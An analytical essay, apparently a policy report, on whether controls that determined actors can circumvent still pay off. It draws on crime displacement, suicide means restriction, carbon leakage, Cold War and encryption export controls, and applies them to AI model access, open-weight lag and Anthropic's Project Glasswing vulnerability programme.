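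The psychologist James Reason's *Human error* (2000) gives the best-known picture of layered defence. Each defence is like a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices line up. Some holes come from what people on the spot do wrong, as when the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another. Others come from "latent conditions" such as understaffing or bad design, which may lie dormant for years.

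Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, review the criticism of Reason's Swiss cheese model. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson objects that it assumes the barriers are independent and leaves the lining up of the holes partly to chance. Sidney Dekker thinks it encourages people to check each component and neglect the system as a whole. Others complain that it does not identify the holes in a real workplace. Larouzee and Le Coze answer that the critics consider only the simplified drawing from 2000 and ignore Reason's earlier versions, and that a picture people in many different jobs can understand is valuable in itself. Reason conceded that no experiment could refute the model, but said he had never meant it to be scientific in that sense.

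Leveson's objection matters most for estimating protection, because whether the layers fail independently makes the difference between 1% and 10% in the two-layer example. It is a fairer criticism of the drawing than of the article, because understaffing is the sort of condition that could weaken several defences together. The American health agency AHRQ gives a medical example in its *Swiss Cheese Model*. Three checks can stop a surgeon from operating on the wrong side of the body: the labels on the X-ray, a mark the surgeon makes when first meeting the patient, and a check of that mark in the operating room. In an emergency, all three can fail, because a technologist may mislabel the film in a hurry and the surgeon may first meet the patient in the operating room, already unconscious.

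Attackers are a worse problem than emergencies because they look for weaknesses. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, observes that Reason's image emphasizes randomness rather than deliberate action. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of beating each of two independent layers on any try. If he learns only that a try failed, he needs about 100 tries on average to beat both. If he can see which layer stopped him and reuse whatever worked, he needs about 20, ten for each layer. Layers therefore protect better when a failed attempt does not reveal which layer stopped it.

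Perneger also surveyed health professionals about the model. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, most of them thought that fixing a hole would make a system safer, but few chose adding a barrier. If the layers are independent, adding one can protect more than fixing a hole. Two layers that each stop 90% of attempts let 1% through. Halving the leak in one of them reduces that to 0.5%, while adding a third 90% layer reduces it to 0.1%.

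Goertzel thinks that checks trained inside one company share blind spots, so an attacker who beats one may beat them all. He uses this to argue for open models, for which many unrelated groups could write checks. He is building such a system himself. He seems right about the blind spots, but a closed company could also buy independent checks from outsiders.

### Weakest links and best shots

Protection can also depend on what many separate parties do. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared ways in which their efforts combine. In the weakest-link case, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest effort provides. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells Hirshleifer's example of Anarchia, a low-lying island where people build dykes against the sea. If the sea rises above the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island. In the best-shot case,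 only the greatest effort counts. Varian illustrates it with a city that has several walls, of which only the highest matters. In the ordinary case, the efforts add up, like the work of many builders on one wall.

When protection is only as strong as its weakest link, a strict country gains nothing by becoming stricter while a lax one stays as it is. It would do more good by helping the lax country improve. Varian shows that protection settles at the level chosen by whoever has the least to gain from it relative to the cost, and that it weakens as the number of parties grows. Koonin treats AI regulation as a weakest-link problem in claiming that no country can limit the AI frontier alone.

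One advantage of weakest-link situations is that nobody can profit by leaving the work to others, since a person who builds a low dyke floods his own land. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the least free riding in the weakest-link case and the most in the best-shot case.

Brooks objects that Hirshleifer's example doesn't work. A landowner on Anarchia could build a dyke around his whole property, including the boundary with his neighbour, and stay dry whatever the neighbour did. This costs more, but he no longer depends on the weakest link. A similar defence is possible against many threats from AI. A company can repair the weaknesses in its own software even if other countries do nothing to restrain hackers. It is much harder for one country to isolate itself from a pandemic.

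Conflicts often combine the two cases. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, note that terrorists attacking a country need only one success, so the agencies defending it must stop every attack. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analysed a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. When there are many fronts, the defender gains nothing from the contest, even with an advantage on each front, and sometimes surrenders without making any effort. This is a rigorous version of the futility argument, but it applies only if there are many fronts and losing one means losing everything.

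Chowdhury and Topolyan point out that the roles reverse when the terrorists are hiding. Then an agency needs to uncover only one plot to expose the network, while the terrorists have to keep every plot secret. The same can be true of smugglers. Suppose customs officers catch 10% of shipments, and a ring sends ten. The chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the officers only seize the goods, the ring loses a tenth of its stock on average. If they use a seizure to trace the rest of the ring, a control that misses nine shipments out of ten will probably break it up.

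### The adoption test

A measure that some attempts get through is worth adopting if the harm it prevents outweighs its downsides, and if no other use of the same money and effort would do more good. For harms that add up, the benefit is the yearly harm multiplied by b(1 − ds). For single-breach harms, it is the size of the disaster multiplied by the fall in its probability. The downsides include what legitimate users lose as well as what the government or developer spends. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of limiting what an AI model knows about viruses, which might hinder bioterrorists but also students and disease researchers.

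Suppose the fraud in the earlier example does $100 million of harm a year. The control prevents 36% of it, or $36 million, and costs $20 million, with honest customers bearing $15 million of that cost. The net gain is $16 million, so the control is better than having no control.

However, the same $20 million might pay for measures that limit the damage after a fraud succeeds. Bernardi and colleagues call for more work on this kind of adaptation. Against spear phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails tailored to particular people, they suggest hiding staff contact details, training staff to recognise the emails, and planting false documents on a company's servers so that stolen files are worth less. In terms of Clymer and colleagues' model, such measures reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage if it does, but they don't make the AI model's safeguards harder to evade.

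If adaptation halved the damage from every fraud, it would prevent $50 million of harm, for a net gain of $30 million. The control would then prevent only $18 million of the remaining $50 million and still cost $20 million, so it would no longer be worth having. The value of a measure that can be circumvented therefore depends on what other measures are already in place.

A much larger expense can be justified when a single breach is enough to cause the harm. If a disaster would cost $10 billion, reducing its probability from 41% to 5% is worth $3.6 billion. But if attackers are likely to make 1,000 attempts, the same measure has almost no value apart from the delay, and the money might be better spent on limiting the damage.

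Nobody knows b, d, s or p precisely. Clymer and colleagues recommend cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution would be "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. It is often easier to calculate how well a measure would have to work to be worth its cost. In the fraud example, before any adaptation, the control breaks even when $100 million × b × 0.6 equals $20 million, so it has to block or deter a third of the attempts. A critic would have to show that it stops fewer than that.

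## When people are blocked, do they simply go elsewhere?

In the fraud example, half of the blocked fraudsters turned to another scheme, but that share was invented. Researchers have tried to measure the real share for several older controls, and their estimates range from almost nobody to almost everybody.

### Crime that moves and crime that stops

When police clear one street corner, drug dealers may move to the next. Offenders can also wait for the police to leave, pick a different target, change their method or take up a different crime. Criminologists call all of these displacement. The opposite, called diffusion of benefits, occurs when crime falls in places that a measure does not cover. This can happen because offenders do not know where the extra policing ends, or because they decide that offending has become too much trouble.

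*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as better locks, cameras and street closures to make crime harder or riskier. Many evaluations looked for displacement in more than one way, which gave 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and a spillover of benefits in 27%.

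The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police officers, breaks these figures down by type of displacement. Where researchers checked for each type, offenders switched to another time in 36% of observations, another target in 33%, another offence in 26%, another place in 23% and another method in 22%. Researchers mostly checked for movement between places, and checked for changes in time in only 5% of observations. Weighting the five types equally would raise the overall figure only slightly, to 28%.

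These percentages measure how often evaluators saw signs of displacement, so 26% is not the share of blocked offenders who went elsewhere. To estimate how much crime moved, Guerette and Bowers needed crime counts from the protected area, the area around it and a comparison area, which only 13 studies provided. When crime moved in those studies, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area, so the measures still did some good overall.

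Studies of police operations have found similar results. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, collected 44 studies of crackdowns, extra patrols and other policing aimed at small areas, and pooled the 16 with adequate data. Some studies allowed several comparisons, so they calculated the result once with each study's most favourable comparison and once with its least favourable. Crime in the policed areas was 28% lower than the trend in the comparison areas implied in the favourable calculation, and 13% lower in the unfavourable one. In the surrounding areas, where displaced crime should have appeared, crime was 12% and 4% lower respectively, though the 4% could easily be chance. These percentages are converted from the reported odds ratios.

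Later reviews found much the same. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) covers 43 studies of programmes in larger areas, which might lead offenders to move further. A pooled analysis of 20 of them showed a significant fall in crime and no significant displacement of crime or spillover of benefits. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of policing concentrated on the few places where most crime happens, and found that benefits were more likely than crime to spread to the surrounding streets.

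### What the crime studies can miss

Most of these evaluations looked for displaced crime in a ring around the protected area, usually over a fairly short period. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing points out that offenders may move to a jurisdiction whose data nobody collects, or switch to crimes that victims rarely report or the police rarely detect, such as shoplifting and internet fraud. Displaced crime may also be spread too thinly for an evaluation to detect. If a crackdown prevents 100 robberies a year on ten streets and 60 of them move to 200 other streets, each of those streets gets less than one extra robbery every three years.

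Many of the studies were also weak. Of the 44 that Bowers and colleagues collected, 57% had no comparison area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating the 26% and 27% figures as a general guide, because the reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or spillover, and many study designs could not establish either.

Offenders may need time to adapt. In a 2004 evaluation of gates that closed off the alleys behind houses, Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield found that burglars eventually began to break in at the front more often. A short study would have missed this change. Even so, burglary in the area fell substantially.

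The most important evidence that people do go elsewhere comes from an experiment the city of Bogotá ran with economists in 2016. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better city services such as street lighting and rubbish collection, both, or neither. The streets that got more patrols or services had modestly less crime, but crime, especially property crime, moved to nearby streets. Counting the nearby streets too, Blattman and colleagues could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2%.

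In an earlier version of the paper, Blattman and colleagues suggested as an explanation that crimes with a lasting motive may move elsewhere, while crimes of passion disappear. A thief who wants money still wants it when a patrol car is parked on his usual street, but someone who would have started a fight may have calmed down by the time he is away from the police.

The results were more hopeful in another Latin American city, Fortaleza, Brazil. Carvalho and Guerra (2025), in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, examined 3,423 police roadblocks there in 2012 and 2013. Officers closed off a stretch of street for five or six hours and searched about 100 vehicles, then set up somewhere else without warning. Violent crime fell by 35% during an average roadblock. It rose by 6% just after the police left, but was lower than usual two to three days later, and Carvalho and Guerra found no shift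 in crime to other blocks within 1.5 kilometres. They think the unpredictability helped because offenders could not tell which streets were safe from police.

The two studies may not conflict. Carvalho and Guerra measured only violent crime, which Blattman and colleagues thought less likely to move. A one-afternoon roadblock also gives offenders less reason to move elsewhere than eight months of patrols do. The Bogotá study has the stronger design because the researchers assigned the streets at random, whereas in Fortaleza the police chose them. The reviews draw mostly on smaller and weaker studies, so they probably make displacement look somewhat rarer than it is.

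### Why many offenders give up

Blocked crime need not reappear elsewhere, because many offenders are not determined to commit a fixed amount of it. In the 1980s, Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright asked burglars what they did when something prevented a burglary, and only 43% said they would look for another opportunity. Some took it as a sign of bad luck and went home for the day.

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whether crime moves depends on how motivated the offender is, how well he knows other places and methods, and whether other opportunities are nearby. Career criminals and people with drug addictions are likely to find another way. A casual shoplifter will probably not cross town if his local supermarket hires a guard. Even determined offenders need time to learn a new area or skill, and they commit fewer crimes in the meantime. Drug dealers cannot move into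 some areas because rivals already control the trade there.

One of the guide's examples is street prostitution in London. After the police increased their presence and the authorities closed some of the streets, researchers found little sign that the women had moved to other areas. Many had been in the trade only because it was an easy way to make money, and they gave it up when it became difficult.

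Offenders who do switch may turn to less serious crimes, as when burglars who can no longer get into houses start stealing from shops.

### Britain's household gas

Suicide prevention is a harder test than petty crime because the people affected may seem extremely determined. Until the 1960s, British homes used gas that contained carbon monoxide, and in 1963 this gas accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales. The gas industry then removed the carbon monoxide over several years, for reasons unrelated to suicide. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) showed that deaths from domestic gas fell along with its carbon monoxide content, among men and women of every age group.

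Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that total suicides in England and Wales also fell, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides were rising in most other European countries. They argue that this was the clearest demonstration so far that removing an opportunity can prevent even deeply motivated acts without displacement.

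By their figures, gas accounted for about 2,290 suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975. If nobody had switched to another method and nothing else had changed, total suicides would have fallen by about as much. They fell by 2,021, which suggests that suicides by other methods replaced roughly 12% of the gas suicides. The true share could be higher if suicides by other methods would otherwise have fallen, or lower if they would have risen anyway, as the trend in the rest of Europe suggests.

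The overall suicide rate did not fall in every country that changed its gas. In national figures compiled by Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021) in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, the rate fell by 33% in England and Wales between the early 1960s and the early 1970s, and by 10% in Scotland over a slightly longer period. But it rose by 31% in the Netherlands and 12% in West Germany.

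Something besides displacement must have affected the Dutch figures, although they look like complete displacement at first. If everyone who would have died from gas had died in some other way, the total would have stayed the same, but it rose. In *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew therefore attribute the increase in other methods in Scotland and the Netherlands to coincidence. This is plausible, but the same rising trend would also hide any displacement that did occur, so the Dutch figures cannot rule it out.

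Lim and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on poisons in 26 countries and found no equivalent shift to other methods overall, tying the changes in other methods to longer trends. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) surveyed 20 earlier reviews of such measures and judged that several kinds work, though they rated 12 of the reviews as critically low in quality. The British case shows that, for controls in general, a confident guess about how determined people are can prove wrong when their behavior is studied closely.

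### Carbon leakage

Climate policy has a similar problem, which economists call leakage. If one country taxes carbon emissions, its steelworks may lose business to steelworks abroad that pay no tax. The country also uses less coal and oil, which lowers their price, so other countries burn more. The leakage rate is the increase in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. At a rate of 20%, a country that cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes causes 20 extra tonnes elsewhere, so the net cut is 80 tonnes. The leakage rate takes the place of ds in the formula b(1 − ds).

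Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, pooled 310 estimates from 25 studies. The average leakage rate was 14%, with most estimates between 5% and 25%. When the models included a border adjustment, which charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods, the average fell to 6%. The charge makes moving production abroad less attractive without making the carbon tax itself stricter.

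These rates come from economic models. Studies of what actually happened have given mixed results. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market had moved emissions abroad. However, the market gave manufacturers many free permits, so they had little reason to move. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, studied the countries that accepted binding limits under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, and estimated that the limits had raised the carbon contained in their imports from countries without such limits by about 8%.

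Steel companies are at least as motivated by profit as burglars are, yet most estimates put leakage well below half. Steelworks are expensive to build and hard to move, and shipping steel costs money. A tight limit lasting decades would presumably cause more leakage than a mild one lasting ten years, because companies eventually have to replace their plants and can choose where to build the new ones.

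### CoCom and the Soviet Union

CoCom, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies controlled exports, is the nearest precedent for controls on chips. It operated from 1949 to 1994, and its members eventually included most of NATO, Japan and Australia. They agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and each government enforced the lists under its own law. No treaty bound them, and neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland did not belong.

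Smugglers, spies and companies inside the alliance all helped the Soviet Union get around Western export controls. In 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized parts of an advanced American VAX computer that a smuggler was sending to the Soviet Union through a chain of companies. In the early 1980s a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence thousands of documents about a large Soviet programme that used spies to acquire Western technology. In the best-known leak, between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the control equipment. American officials thought the sale had done serious damage, though Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived. Japan tightened its export law after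 the affair became public in 1987.

The Soviet Union also made its own versions. In the late 1960s its planners decided to base a family of computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The first Soviet machines appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. The planners had a substitute, but it was several years out of date, and copying meant they would keep following IBM.

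American Action Forum's judgement that CoCom delayed technology without preventing its spread fits these cases. It is much less clear how much of the delay CoCom caused. Soviet factories had little incentive to adopt new methods, and the Soviet computer industry would probably have been behind even with free access to Western equipment. Nobody can precisely separate the effect of the embargo from that of weak incentives, because there is no Soviet Union without an embargo to compare against. However, the Soviet government's heavy spending on theft and smuggling suggests that the embargo did withhold things the country could not easily make.

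### Strong encryption

In the 1990s the United States tried to control the export of encryption software, which cost nothing to copy. Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The government treated strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export only versions with short keys, often of 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a strong version to Americans and a weak one to everybody else. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message protected by one.

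People abroad who wanted strong encryption could get it despite US export rules. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and people overseas were soon using it. The rules did not cover printed books, so Zimmermann's supporters later published PGP's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

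By then, American software companies were also losing foreign customers to competitors who could sell strong encryption, and online shopping needed secure connections across borders. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the limits on publishing source code violated free speech, although the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. The Clinton administration dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

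The controls had some effect while they lasted. Most people abroad used whatever encryption came with their browser, so ordinary traffic was weakly protected for several years, which presumably helped American intelligence agencies. But the people those agencies most wanted to watch had the most reason to install something better.

The weak ciphers also remained in use after the policy ended in 2000. Developers had built them into web software so that it would work with the export versions, and much of that software still supported them fifteen years later. In 2015 researchers disclosed two vulnerabilities, FREAK and Logjam, that came from this leftover support. Either could let an attacker spy on connections that users believed were secure, including those between Americans and American websites. When FREAK became public, more than a third of the web servers with certificates that browsers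 trusted still accepted the export ciphers. David Adrian and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that Logjam affected 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular. Browser makers and website operators had to fix these vulnerabilities.

A control that keeps a product from some people can simply be lifted. But the encryption rules required companies to make a deliberately weaker product, which nobody could recall when the rules changed.

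### What makes displacement likely

Commitment matters most where a person's motive lasts longer than the obstacle. The Soviet government wanted advanced computers for forty years, and the thieves of Bogotá wanted money throughout the experiment. Many London prostitutes and would-be burglars gave up because they had other things they could do. The British gas case shows how easily we can overestimate commitment when we infer it from the seriousness of an act, so evidence about what people did when they were blocked is more useful than assumptions about their character.

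When people are determined to get around a control, its effect depends on how good the substitutes are. Foreign encryption was as good as American encryption, so export controls only slightly delayed users abroad who wanted it. The Soviet copies of IBM's computers, by contrast, were worse than the originals. A control on a product with poor substitutes can therefore do a lot of good even if everyone it targets switches, because they all end up with a worse product.

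Switching to a substitute also requires a supplier who is free to sell it. CoCom's export controls depended on every member, and the Toshiba case showed how much one company could undo. In Branger and Quirion's review, border charges cut the average leakage rate by more than half because they reached suppliers outside the country that had imposed the carbon price. No such step was possible with encryption, because hundreds of suppliers in dozens of countries already offered it and a single free program could serve the whole world.

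If a control makes something scarce, its price rises, and so does the reward for anyone who finds another way to supply it. When police arrest one dealer in a profitable drug market, another may simply take their place. By contrast, few people earn money by helping shoplifters find less well-guarded shops, which is one reason the findings on petty crime look so encouraging.

Displacement is likely to be nearly complete only when a determined buyer can get something just as good from a seller whom nobody restricts, as with encryption. The Soviet Union had the motive but no equal substitute, and most people affected by the British gas change did not take the alternatives they had.

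### States and AI companies

The crime reviews are a poor guide to how governments and large companies behave. They mostly concern individuals who act on impulse, have little money and know only a few neighbourhoods. A government can pay thousands of people to look for alternatives, and an AI company can hire the skills it lacks. The 26% from Guerette and Bowers is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a Chinese laboratory will find another source of computing power. In their commitment and what they stand to gain, states and AI companies seem much closer to the Soviet Union than to a casual thief.

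Displacement can also take longer to appear after an embargo. The Bogotá experiment was long at eight months, but a government that responds to an embargo by starting a domestic industry may need ten years to get results. Displacement measured soon after a chip control begins will therefore understate the eventual amount, most obviously in the case of China's effort to make its own chips.

Whether people find another source depends as much on what is being controlled as on who is being blocked. Advanced chips resemble the milling machines and computers on CoCom's lists, since few companies can make them and each one has to be shipped. Model weights resemble encryption software, because one publisher anywhere can supply everybody at almost no cost. The evidence from CoCom gives some reason to expect that chip controls can impose a real delay, while the evidence from encryption suggests that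 withholding a model's weights will restrain determined users only until somebody else publishes a comparable model.

The crime research may apply best to people who misuse AI casually. Somebody who asks a hosted model for help with a scam and gets a refusal may well drop the idea, like the burglars who went home. But trying another model is easier than travelling to another shop, as a shoplifter must, so the share who switch could be higher than the 22% to 36% in the crime reviews would suggest, even if those figures measured people. Developers could check what users do after a refusal on their own services, but they can't see what the same users do on a competitor's service or on a model running at home. Criminologists have the same problem when offenders move to the next city.

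## What is a delay worth?

If somebody else eventually publishes a comparable model, withholding a model's weights only delays determined users. Chip controls may work the same way, since CoCom's export controls seem to have delayed Soviet technology without stopping it. The value of a delay depends on how long it lasts and what people do in the meantime.

### Frontier and fixed-capability targets

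In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, responds to people who want more than a delay. She shares their expectation that AI will soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new disease. She also agrees that some people will try, that nobody can reliably stop them at present, and that one success could kill thousands or millions. But she rejects their conclusion that the only way to manage the risk is strict nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous models out of most people's hands.

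She takes the clearest statement of the opposing case from a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to track advanced chips, developers to lock down the weights of models that people could misuse, and safeguards that keep models from helping attackers. These measures are meant to stop terrorists and other malicious people, and the paper deals separately with the race between great powers. The case is strong because a single breach is enough to cause the harms it concerns, so a control that can be circumvented may only postpone them.

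Toner objects that these controls would weaken every year. Training the best model in the world costs more and more, but the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Bernardi and colleagues give an early example. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. By 2022 the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 at about 10% of that cost. Toner thought that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster often became possible on a gaming chip within a couple of years. The delay may be even shorter, since researchers at Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models of a year earlier or less, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

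Toner distinguishes two kinds of target. A frontier target is whatever the most advanced models are at the time. Only a few companies can afford to build them, so a government can hope to monitor those companies. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox. The ability stays just as dangerous as more people become able to obtain it, so a government trying to deny it to everyone would have to supervise a few large companies at first, then hundreds of small ones, and eventually private individuals. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and anyone with a large plot of land was a suspect.

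The same control can suit one goal but not another. Toner thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping someone from running eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips. Terrorist misuse requires a fixed level of AI capability, so she thinks controls on access to AI cannot permanently prevent it.

Some supporters of open models conclude from this that nobody should try to restrict access. Toner replies that this does nothing about the danger. The argument that restriction is futile succeeds against permanent denial, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, but not against a control meant to gain a year. When Toner presses advocates of nonproliferation, she finds that many want roughly that kind of delay, with open releases of new capabilities coming a year or two later and defenders having time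 to prepare.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During that time people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Suppose defences against some new capability take 12 months to build. If everyone gets the capability on the day it appears, attackers have 12 months to use it against unprepared targets. If a control holds it back for eight months and defenders start work at once, attackers have only four months. If defenders wait to start until the capability is public, attackers still have 12 months, starting eight months later.

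In general, let T be the number of months the defences take, s the month in which defenders start, counted from the capability's first appearance, and D the length of the delay. The number of months of exposure is

T + s − D,

or zero if that is negative.

| Delay | Defenders start | Defences ready | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 0 | Month 12 | 12 |
| 8 months | 3 months early | Month 9 | 1 |
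| 8 months | Month 0 | Month 12 | 4 |
| 8 months | Month 4 | Month 16 | 8 |
| 8 months | Month 8 | Month 20 | 12 |

Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to postpone wide availability, and she approves of the usual practice of keeping frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. The other is to forecast a capability before it arrives, which corresponds to the row where defenders start early. She praises companies that test how much their models help people make biological weapons. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this to mean the buffer for that capability had already begun.

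The value of a shorter exposure depends on the harm. If each exposed month carried a 5% chance of a disaster (an invented figure), the chance would be 46% over 12 months and 19% over four. The example also assumes that defences do nothing until they are complete, which is too pessimistic for something like fixing software. If defenders fixed flaws at a steady rate for 12 months, immediate release would expose them to the equivalent of six months with every flaw open. After an eight-month delay, only a third of the flaws would remain, and the exposure would equal two-thirds of a month. The delay would then remove about nine-tenths of the exposure, and more if defenders fixed the worst flaws first.

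A delay has some value even if nobody uses it, because a disaster next year is better than the same disaster now, and new defensive tools may turn up in the meantime. But a delay that people use is worth much more.

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to think about how to use the time a delay provides. They distinguish capability-modifying interventions, which control what AI systems exist and who gets them, from adaptation, which reduces the harm from a given capability once people have it. They compare this to climate policy, where cutting emissions is one task and building flood defences is another.

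Adaptation can intervene before somebody misuses a capability, between the misuse and the first harm, or between the first harm and its wider effects. For example, better detection of intruders might discourage AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure. AI-assisted cyberdefence and sharing information about attacks might make an attempt fail, and spare capacity and plans for rapid repair would limit the damage if it succeeded. Toner's suggestions extend well beyond AI and, for biological threats, include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to make vaccines quickly. She says that she is no expert in biology or cybersecurity and means her suggestions only as a sketch.

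### How long the delay lasts now

The usual measure of the buffer is the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, because nobody can restrict a capability once the weights of a model that has it are public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap on 3 December 2026 by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well on an index that combines many tests. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

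Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. By Raschka's figures, several major open-weight models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at launch.

Epoch AI's estimates of the general gap are similar, averaging about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. Open models seem to be further behind in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) bases its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with closed models.

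The British government's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking in the summer, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two sets of tests. On short tasks that each need one hacking skill, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the time, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks against a company network, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. The institute treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and a model can get stuck for reasons unrelated to hacking. It also thinks it slightly underestimated open models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

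If defences take 12 months and defenders start at once, a delay of four to seven months leaves five to eight months of exposure. The delay may be longer in practice because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have had models this good before they released them. A developer can give defenders private access to such a model before release.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities (Anthropic 2026). It did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool.

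The exclusive period lasted four to five months. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that comparable models "have now arrived", in this case without meaningful safeguards.

Some people had thought the restriction pointless well before then. In June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, commented on a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By his account, the agencies no longer thought AI's offensive abilities could be kept in safe hands, and he agreed. But they advised organizations to prepare, and a buffer gives them time to do that. At the time, AISI was comparing the best open-weight model with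 closed models from February or earlier, so defenders with Mythos still had some of their lead.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners, then about 50 organisations, had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

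Nobody outside the partner companies knows how many of the 10,000 they have fixed, because companies often repair their own software without announcing it. The record is much better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

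| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Among the more serious flaws, they had patched 75 of 530 by May. There is no count for the day GLM-5.3 came out. On 8 September, Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed, though the ledger shows fewer fixes than Anthropic's running totals. Maintainers had therefore probably patched a few hundred flaws before the release, out of thousands that were waiting.

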